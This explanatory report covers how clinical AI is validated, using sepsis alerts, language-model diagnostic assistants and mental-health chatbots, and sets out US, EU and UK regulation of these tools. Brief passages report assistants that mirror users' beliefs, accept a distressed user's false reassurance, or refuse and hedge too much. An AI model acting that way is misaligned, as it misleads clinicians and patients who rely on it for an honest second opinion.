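# Validating AI Outputs in Medicine and Mental Health: Uncertainty Estimates and Sound Recommendations as Conditions of Deployment

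## What has to be validated, and the terms used

Hospitals, clinics and software companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate patients' risks, suggest diagnoses and answer health questions from the public. Validation means checking, before and during use, that such a system performs well enough for a stated task. In medicine, it has to cover both the system's confidence and its advice. If the system gives patients a 20% chance of having a disease, about one in five of them should have it. Its advice should be right for the person who receives it.

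These systems are already common. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US acute care hospitals had predictive AI connected to their electronic health records in 2024. A poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

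In this report, the *deployer* is the hospital, clinic or company that puts an AI system into use, whether or not it built the model. The *intended use* is the stated task, users, patients and setting for which a system is offered.

### Three running examples

The first example is a hospital score for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, a large US vendor of health record software, sells the best-studied one. The software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. When the score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start antibiotics. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were running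 the current version in August 2025.

A missed sepsis case delays treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. A false alarm takes up staff attention and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Most alerts are false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases at four health systems, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis.

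The second example is an assistant, built on a language model, that suggests diagnoses to a doctor. The doctor enters a summary of the case and gets back a short list of possible diseases, usually with reasons and proposed tests. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts such tools by what their makers allow them to do. Answering "What is MRI?" belongs to the lowest level. The assistant belongs two levels up, in decision support, along with tools that answer whether an MRI is appropriate for a particular patient. If the doctor follows a wrong suggestion, the patient is treated for a disease they do not have while the real one progresses. The doctor may catch the error if something in the output prompts a second look.

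In the third example, a chatbot that people turn to when they are distressed, no clinician reviews the output before someone acts on it. The output is a conversation that includes advice, such as to rest, talk to a friend or call a crisis line, and the person who acts on it may be alone and unwell. The chatbot can misjudge urgency in two directions. *Under-triage* means advising less urgent care than the case needs, as when a chatbot offers breathing exercises to someone who has described a plan for suicide. *Over-triage* means advising more urgent care than needed, as when it sends a person with ordinary grief to an emergency department.

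Companies have worked more on suicide than on any other danger. Tests by Common Sense Media (2025), which reviews technology for families, found that chatbots responded much better to suicidal thoughts but still consistently missed warning signs of other common conditions, including eating disorders and psychosis, and failed to direct users to care.

Much of the use of chatbots for mental health support falls outside any intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) covers both general-purpose chatbots that people use for company and products built for it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized no mental-health chatbot of either kind. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which almost half of the generative-AI users with severe psychological distress turned to these tools for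 help. The Advisory Board's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI* (2026) reports that 19.2% of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That survey did not separate therapy products from general ones.

### Why fluent text does not show how sure the system is

The assistant and the chatbot both run on a language model, a program that takes text and calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Developers first train it to predict how passages from a very large body of text continue, then train it further so that its continuations read as helpful answers. To write a reply, the program picks one word or piece of a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

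The model's next word is usually chosen partly by chance. Suppose the reply so far reads "The most likely diagnosis is", and the model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 55% and "pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung) 30%. A doctor who asks the same question ten times would typically get pneumonia five or six times and embolism about three times. An operator can remove this randomness by having the program always choose the most probable word, but the answer can still change with the phrasing of the question. Ye and colleagues collect studies in which outputs changed after edits that did not affect the meaning, such as new formatting or a different order of multiple-choice options. They also describe assistants that mirror a user's beliefs instead of correcting them, which is a problem in a tool meant to offer a second opinion.

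The 55% in this example is the probability that the word "pneumonia" comes next, not the chance that the patient has pneumonia. Two names for the same diagnosis, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", therefore split its probability between them. The reader normally sees none of these numbers. "The most likely diagnosis is pneumonia" looks the same whether the model gave that word 55% or 99%, because the same procedure produces the grammar and tone in both cases. A user can ask the model how sure it is, and the level it states, in words or as a percentage, is its *verbalized confidence*. But this answer is also generated text, and nobody should trust it until a test has compared it with how often the model's answers are right.

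Users' impressions are a poor substitute for such a test. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. KFF found that 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly feel confident that they can tell whether the information it gives them is true, but neither survey checked whether the answers were accurate.

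### The properties to test

*Discrimination* is how well a score ranks people who have a condition above people who do not. A sepsis score discriminates well if a randomly chosen patient with sepsis nearly always scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the score puts such a pair in the right order. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

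*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a score assigns each of 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them should turn out to have it.

A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. If every score in a hospital were halved, the order of the patients would stay the same, so the AUROC would not change, but every stated risk would be half of what it was. Dutta and colleagues found good discrimination with poor calibration when they ran Epic's current model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.89, which is good, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. However high they set the threshold, no more than half of the patients above it had sepsis. A nurse who read the score as a percentage would have badly overestimated the risk for the highest-scoring patients.

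An *uncertainty estimate* is any number, set or phrase that indicates how likely an output is to be wrong. "Pneumonia, 70%" contains one, and so does "pneumonia or embolism, and the summary is not enough to tell which". *Conformal prediction* is a method that returns a set of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A deployer can also make the system's behaviour depend on the estimate. In *abstention*, the system declines to answer, for instance when the doctor's summary leaves out the patient's age. In *handover*, it passes the case to a person, as when a chatbot connects a user to a crisis counsellor.

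*Recommendation alignment* means that the advised action fits clinical standards, the patient's circumstances and wishes, and the system's stated findings and uncertainty. An assistant fails this requirement if it correctly identifies strep throat but recommends penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

An invented case shows why calibration and advice need separate tests. Suppose that 100 people come to an emergency department with chest pain and 10 of them are having a heart attack. An assistant correctly judges whether 95 of the 100 are having one, and it attaches 99% confidence to every answer. It is accurate but overconfident, because a reader should expect one error at 99% confidence and there are five. If the department sends only answers below 95% confidence to a second doctor, that doctor will see none of the five errors.

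Suppose a system gives each of the same 100 patients a 10% chance of a heart attack. Its calibration is perfect for this group, but it has no discrimination. It then advises all of them to go home and see their own doctor next week. That advice is dangerous even though the probability is correct, because a 10% chance of a heart attack calls for a heart tracing and blood tests the same day. The system would pass a calibration test, so someone would have to examine the advice itself to find the fault.

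All of these tests need a *reference standard*, the judgment or outcome against which the tester scores an output as right or wrong. The choice of standard can change a model's measured performance. When Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis, the share of encounters that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

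### Developer validation and deployer validation

A developer validates a model on the data it has to show that the design works, while a deployer validates the system on its own patients, with its own staff, software and alert threshold. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, describes the relationship between vendors and health systems as a compact in which vendors explicitly promise a level of performance and health systems commission and govern the checks. To hold a vendor to a promise, the deployer needs an *acceptance criterion*, a performance level fixed before testing that the system must meet to be released. For example, the system might have to catch at least 80% of sepsis cases with no more than eight alerts for each true one.

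Epic's first sepsis model shows what can go wrong without the second check. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the external tests and found an AUROC of 0.65, with results at individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Much of the gap came from the reference standard. The developer had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model could therefore be credited with detecting cases that doctors had already spotted. When Michigan researchers later used only data from before any tests or treatment, its accuracy was no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used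 AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients.

In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic reasonably pointed out that most of the pooled studies tested first-generation models, and that it advises customers to validate locally. Its current sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own records, has done better in testing. Wong and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

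Even so, a correct figure from the developer did not settle how well the model would work at a particular hospital. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would miss many more cases than expected. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to leave out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Only the hospital itself can measure how fast it draws and processes blood.

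The pattern extends beyond sepsis. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* reviews models that predict sudden kidney damage. In all but one of the studies that reported both internal and external results, discrimination was no higher in external tests than in internal ones. The exception tested a small group of children. Of the 13 studies the review compares, 11 did not report calibration.

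The gap between the two validations is even wider for language models. The company that trains the model often has no part in the product that a patient sees. The deployer adds its own instructions, documents and users, a combination that the developer's exam scores don't cover. The developer may also replace the model after release. *Drift* is a change in performance over time, whether it comes from a new model or from new patients or practices.

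A *silent trial*, also called shadow deployment, gathers local evidence without risk to patients by running the system on live cases while hiding its outputs from those giving care. Dutta and colleagues tested the sepsis score this way. Hiding the outputs also prevents them from influencing the clinical decisions used to judge their accuracy. Wong and colleagues studied alerts that clinicians could see, and their definition of sepsis required an order for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it count as correct. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new model, which makes a large distortion less likely.

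Only partial data exist on how many deployers do such checks. Chang and colleagues found that, among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 82% had evaluated accuracy for at least some of their models and 71% had done so for all or most, while 15% of respondents did not know. The survey asked about accuracy, bias and monitoring after release, but had no separate question on calibration.

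## What medical-device and clinical-software regulators ask for

In the United States, the rules for a clinical AI system depend mainly on whether it counts as a medical device. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technology it runs on. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary from a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices." GenAI, or generative AI, produces text or images and includes the language models behind the diagnostic assistant and the chatbot.

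### Which of the three examples is a device

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software for clinicians from the definition of a device. A program must meet four conditions to be excluded. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

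In its guidance on clinical decision support, updated in January 2026, the FDA explains how it interprets these conditions. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, picks out two questions from the guidance: whether the software supports the professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can check the reasoning.

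The second question is a problem for sepsis alerts, because a nurse who receives one has little time and cannot work back from a score of 60 to the blood pressures and lab values that produced it. FDA guidance has given software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Yet Epic's first sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA review, so a hospital should not assume that the FDA has reviewed a widely used product.

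The diagnostic assistant has a better case for staying outside device law because a doctor can compare its reasons with the patient's record. Those reasons may not describe how the language model reached its answer, but the doctor can still judge whether they are sound. The assistant would become a device if it also read chest X-rays. In the 2026 update, the FDA also said it would not enforce device rules against some tools that offer a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

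The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so a chatbot for patients does not qualify. A chatbot offered to treat depression is a device, but one offered for relaxation or general wellness usually isn't. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA does not currently regulate commercial chatbots and has loosened some limits on what counts as a wellness product. The FDA's TEMPO pilot programme has also let some companies collect real-world data without prior authorization. One participant, Limbic, delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

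The chatbot can therefore reach users with the least regulatory review of the three examples. Some US states have passed their own laws on mental-health chatbots, which the next section covers.

### What is binding and what is not

For a device, the binding requirements come from the statute, the FDA's regulations and the terms of the product's authorization. Guidance describes the FDA's current thinking, but a company may meet the law in another way. A discussion paper has less force than guidance because the agency has not yet settled on a position. None of the documents below sets a numerical threshold for calibration.

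| Document | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US device law and each product's authorization | Binding on manufacturers | Evidence that the product is safe and effective for its intended use |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support, January 2026 | Guidance | Which software for clinicians falls outside device law |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Issued as a draft | Evidence to include in a submission |
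| FDA guidance on planned changes | Guidance, under a power granted by Congress | Updates a manufacturer may make without a new submission |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI, August 2026 | None | Possible ways to rate risk, test and monitor |
| US health-record certification rules | Binding on developers of certified products; the government has proposed to drop the AI part | Disclosure of how predictive tools were validated |
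| EU AI Act | Binding, with most duties for medical AI postponed | Accuracy, information for deployers, human oversight |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Binding on manufacturers | Safety and performance of the device |

No regulator has set a limit on how far a stated risk may differ from the observed rate, such as allowing a stated risk of 20% to turn out to be 25% but not 30%. The manufacturer or deployer has to choose that limit and defend it.

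### Evidence in a submission, and changes after it

In the January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asked manufacturers to describe the model, the data behind it and the test results, including results for different groups of patients. It also asked for confidence intervals, which show how precisely a study measured something. If a device catches 80% of sepsis cases in a test, the interval might run from 74% to 85%. A nurse who needs to know how likely the device is to be wrong about a particular patient needs a separate uncertainty estimate for that output. A manufacturer could report narrow confidence intervals for a device that doesn't provide these estimates.

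The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI at its first meeting in November 2024. According to the FDA's summary, the agenda covered evaluation before release, risk management and monitoring after release. The committee's advice, including any advice to describe uncertainty estimates in a submission, does not bind manufacturers or the agency. In 2026, the FDA included uncertainty in a list of things a generative AI device might have to be tested for.

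AI products also change after authorization. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan for a sepsis score might allow yearly retraining on data from recent patients, provided discrimination and calibration stay within stated limits. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). By the Digital Health Advisory Committee's second meeting, in November 2025, the FDA was calling its guidance on these plans critical for AI submissions, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI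 Considerations*.

A hospital should ask for its vendor's plan for software changes, since the hospital may be running a later version than the one in the published tests. Such plans are harder to write for language models. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), by the health-care law firm Hall Render, points out that changes to the underlying model, its instructions or the documents it retrieves can be difficult to specify in advance.

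### Has the FDA already cleared a language model?

Reports conflict on whether the FDA has authorized a device that uses generative AI. In June 2026, UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes app. The company bills the app as the first cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models," according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. But after the FDA published a discussion paper in August, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none that was generative.

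The FDA cleared the app under the number K253281 in a letter dated December 23, 2025 (FDA, 2025). It put the app in an existing category, and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the app as a drug dose calculator. According to the FDA's decision summary, people with type 2 diabetes can use the app to record their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and medication, including by voice or text, and it gives them instructions from their treatment plan.

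Steptoe's account of the design explains most of the conflict. The patient's own doctor defines the treatment plan, and a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin adjustment, so the same readings always lead to the same dose. The language model handles only the conversation. The FDA could therefore have cleared a product that contains a language model and still count no generative AI devices among its authorizations. That would be consistent with both statements, though the department did not explain how it counts.

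UpDoc is therefore a weak precedent for a language model that chooses a diagnosis or a dose itself. A deployer would still have to test the conversation, because if the model records a spoken glucose reading of 115 as 150, even a correct algorithm will calculate the dose from the wrong number.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, its most detailed thinking so far on devices that rely on generative AI. The 30-page paper has 26 numbered questions, with comments due by October 19. The page for the paper describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper does not set out expectations about evidence, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. Covington notes that the agency took a similar path with AI devices in general,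 starting with a discussion paper in 2019 and issuing key guidance years later.

Software testers usually check a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but the FDA wrote that with generative AI the range of both "may be too large for such testing to be practical." *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes that passage and the agency's proposed alternative, a "competency-based approach" modeled on how doctors qualify. Medical students pass exams on a selection of problems and then work under supervision. A device would likewise go through a set of benchmark tests and then some form of confirmation in clinical conditions. The FDA would evaluate the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone." A foundation model is the general-purpose model, often from another company, on which the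 product runs.

#### The risk grid

How much evidence a device needs would depend on its place on a grid. One axis measures how independently the software acts, with four levels: offering information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting entirely on its own. The other axis measures how bad the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

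The FDA's examples, as Innolitics reports them, show that the two axes can vary independently. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. When software acts without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971, an international standard that rates a device's risks by the probability and severity of harm. Software that acts more independently gives people fewer chances to catch an error, which raises the probability of harm.

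The FDA treats how directive an output is as a matter of degree. Hall Render reports that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The agency also raises conversations that start with general information and move towards instructions. Tests that use only single questions would miss this shift. For example, a chatbot might first explain what panic attacks are and, ten messages later, tell the user that her chest pain is a panic attack and that she can stay at home.

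#### Ten elements to test

Manufacturers would choose among ten elements according to the device's intended use and risk. The descriptions below follow Innolitics' summary of the FDA's appendix.

| Element | What a test would look for |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical recognition and escalation | How soon the device recognises danger as a case develops; false reassurance; too little or too much escalation |
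| Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Whether users can push the device outside its intended use; refusing too much also fails |
| Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence, especially where the evidence is contested or out of date |
| Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, drug interactions, reasons to avoid a treatment |
| Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions, a complete list of possible diagnoses, settling on an answer too early |
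| Quantitative and measurement analysis | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication and comprehension | Language the user understands, empathy, pressure on the user, uncritical trust in the device |
| Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, rephrased questions, reordered input, long conversations |
| Subgroup performance | Results by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
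| Agentic competencies | For systems that carry out several steps: safe planning, noticing errors in their tools, stopping for a person before an irreversible step |

Of the ten elements, the one on calibration, uncertainty and deferral bears most directly on whether a system's confidence is justified. According to Innolitics, the FDA would count false confidence on contested or outdated information as a safety failure. This is stricter than marking answers right or wrong. For example, if two professional bodies disagree about when to start a drug, an assistant that states one position as settled fact may match the answer key and still fail. The assistant should say that the guidance conflicts and defer by leaving the choice to the doctor.

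A manufacturer could build this test from questions with a settled answer, questions on which experts disagree, and questions whose standard answer has recently changed. The tester would measure calibration on the settled questions and, on the others, check whether the device's answers mention the disagreement or the change. A device that hedged on everything would not pass, because refusing too much counts as a failure under the element on scope. The FDA has not suggested a figure for how close stated confidence must come to observed accuracy. Hall Render reports that manufacturers would set the scoring and the acceptance criteria before testing.

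The escalation element concerns when a device should tell someone to get urgent help. The FDA would look at both under-triage (too little escalation) and over-triage (too much). Under-triage delays care, while over-triage, according to Hall Render, leads to unnecessary care, strain on services, anxiety and a loss of trust over time. A chatbot that sent every user to the emergency department would never miss a crisis but would still fail because of over-triage.

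The FDA also asks how long a device takes to escalate as a case unfolds. A user might first write about poor sleep, mention several messages later that he has been giving away his belongings, and then say his family would be better off without him. A chatbot that offers a crisis line when he mentions his belongings gets help to him sooner than one that waits for the remark about his family, though both reach the right answer. Resistance to false reassurance matters for the same reason. A model with the tendency to agree with people that Ye and colleagues describe may accept a user's insistence that he is fine.

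#### Who marks the answers

Many of these tests have no single correct response, so a panel has to judge the answers. The FDA would want the judges to be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. This expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps clients build such tests, takes this to mean that a language model may serve as a judge, and welcomes that because expert time is expensive. It has promoted the method since 2024, and its proposals included having engineers and radiologists audit the model's grading.

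Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible comparisons for deciding whether a device performs well enough: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". For a tool that supports a doctor, the FDA might instead judge the combined performance of doctor and device. These comparisons are better suited to testing a tool's recommendations than its confidence. An assistant could match the median doctor's accuracy and still be badly overconfident, so a manufacturer using such a comparison would have to report calibration separately.

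#### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmark results may not predict performance in real use, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm them. The least demanding is a retrospective evaluation, in which the manufacturer runs the device on inputs from past patients. The second is shadow deployment, the silent trial described earlier. In the third, trained actors play patients, so testers can simulate a suicidal crisis without endangering anyone. In the fourth, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases. The fifth is a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and sometimes randomly assigns them to care with or without the device.

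The FDA says that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case." A sepsis score is well suited to a silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the output, because the hospital later finds out who had sepsis. Silent trials don't suit chatbots because the user has to see the replies for the conversation to continue. Testing a chatbot with actors is more practical, although they know they are safe and may not write the way a frightened person does. The FDA also concedes that these studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints", meaning they may be too small to show whether patients do better, and asks how large they should be.

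#### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after it

The FDA's most consequential question is whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely once it is in use. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and checking for drift. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring.

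Innolitics argues strongly for the exchange. It says that a study before release tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The firm's clients would save money under such a policy, but it is right that a test of ordinary size can miss rare errors. If a chatbot missed none of 300 simulated crises, its true miss rate could still be close to 1%, which would mean up to 1,000 missed cases among 100,000 people in crisis.

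The objection to this exchange is that monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients, and only if someone learns what happened next. A hospital eventually finds out whether a patient had sepsis. When a distressed person stops replying to a chatbot, the company usually can't tell whether he felt better, gave up on it or came to harm. The exchange therefore makes more sense for hospital tools than for consumer chatbots. Lenz, a device-regulation specialist, doubts that the FDA will make the exchange at all. The agency has told manufacturers that data collected after release could settle some doubts about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to act on that.

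Monitoring also has to cover changes that the manufacturer did not make. If a foundation model's developer updates it, every product built on it may behave differently. The FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such updates, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including known failures, results by patient group and commitments to give notice of updates. The manufacturer would remain responsible for showing that its own product is safe. A deployer can already require notice of model changes in its contract.

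Covington notes that in the paper the FDA does not say which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. Lenz makes the more fundamental objection that acceptance criteria should follow from a device's design requirements, and the FDA has not discussed how to write such requirements for software whose output varies. Until someone does, two manufacturers could run the same calibration test and set very different pass marks.

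### How industry, doctors and patients responded

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the grid as a way to think about risk but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on it. The Chamber argues that without these, manufacturers will describe similar products differently, and that sharp boundaries will encourage them to design around the categories. It prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general "competency", which might suggest human-like ability. It agrees with the FDA that the risk assessment should account for both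 too much and too little escalation.

The Chamber and the FDA differ most over software for patients. The FDA is considering whether such software carries more risk, because patients may be less able to tell when an output is unreliable. The Chamber opposes presuming that it does, and wants the agency to look at how an output leads to action, including who reviews it first. A tool that prepares a patient for next month's appointment is less dangerous than one that tells her to change her medication today. But by the same test, a mental-health chatbot is high-risk, because the user may act within minutes and nobody reviews the advice first.

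Provider groups focused on who should be responsible for errors. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because they think a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. The American Medical Association has called for oversight in proportion to risk. An earlier FDA request for comments, on measuring how AI devices perform in practice, produced a similar split. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups said manufacturers should do it, and device companies opposed new requirements. In the same round, the American Hospital Association asked the FDA not to apply any new standards to decision-support tools that fall outside device law, as 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*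 reports. Many diagnostic assistants would then face neither device review nor the new standards.

The providers are right that a hospital cannot inspect a vendor's training data, but the vendor also cannot see local conditions, such as how fast the hospital processes blood tests. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working, and institutions should vet them and use them responsibly. In her experience, vendors do not always do their part.

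### Health-record certification rules

A separate US rule, issued in 2024 and known as HTI-1, covers predictive tools whether or not they are medical devices. The health department certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to avoid losing some Medicare payments. Since the start of 2025, HTI-1 has required developers of certified software to give users a plain-language description of each predictive tool they supply. The rule lists 31 items for the description, including the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, the data behind it, how the developer checked it for fairness, whether anyone validated it on outside data, and measures of its validity.

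For a hospital considering a sepsis score, this disclosure is often the quickest way to find out what the vendor has tested. The rule requires developers to disclose information but sets no minimum performance. A developer can report an AUROC, say nothing about calibration and still comply. For some items, including outside validation, the developer may state that the information is not available. That answer is useful because the hospital then knows that its own test may be the first.

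In December 2025 the department proposed to remove these requirements as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. A hospital that wants the information should therefore require the same items in its purchase contract. It should also require a comparison of predicted and observed risk on patients like its own, which the rule does not require.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's AI Act, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. EU device law requires this for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the sepsis score and the diagnostic assistant would normally both be high-risk. Systems that sort emergency patients by urgency are high-risk under a separate provision of the Act. A wellness chatbot with no medical purpose would mostly be exempt from the duties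 attached to high-risk systems, but its provider must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system.

Three articles of the EU AI Act bear on validation. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires those instructions to explain the system's limits and, where applicable, how to interpret its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, understand what it can and cannot do, and override it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. A provider could satisfy the wording of Article 15 by declaring an AUROC. But Article 13 is meant to help users interpret the output, and a nurse can hardly do that without knowing whether a score of 60 means a 60% risk. A deployer therefore has good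 reason to ask for calibration results as well.

These duties are not yet in force for medical AI. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in effect since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported both new dates in July 2026. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these articles would not apply to them directly. Meanwhile, EU device law still requires manufacturers to show clinical evidence for their software.

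In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which apply to software with a medical purpose. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Many software products are in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance, and the MHRA has long planned to move more of them into classes that require outside review. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

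England also places a direct duty on the deployer. Under the clinical safety standard DCB0160, a health organisation that introduces a digital system must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and argue in writing that the remaining risks are acceptable. A hospital installing the sepsis score would record "staff read the score as a percentage" as a hazard and state what it had done to address it. It would need evidence like Dutta and colleagues' calibration results to support that entry.

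## Mental-health chatbot laws and professional standards

Most chatbots that people use for mental health fall outside FDA review because their makers offer them for general use, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or as wellness products for problems such as stress and loneliness. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) put the number of mental-health apps on the market in the tens of thousands, very few of which the agency had reviewed.

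Even some apps that count as devices face no review, because the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against certain low-risk software. One example is an app that gives people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition a "skill of the day" to use when their anxiety rises.

Companies and their critics disagree about whether a chatbot belongs in the wellness category. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records both sides of the argument at a November 2025 meeting. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes a consumer app called Ash for stress and relationship problems, argued that such products carry little risk and that current policy already covers them. Diana Zuckerman, a health researcher, replied that the categories overlap and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her point matters more for validation because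 a company cannot control who writes to its chatbot. It therefore has to test how the chatbot handles a suicidal user, even if it markets the product for stress.

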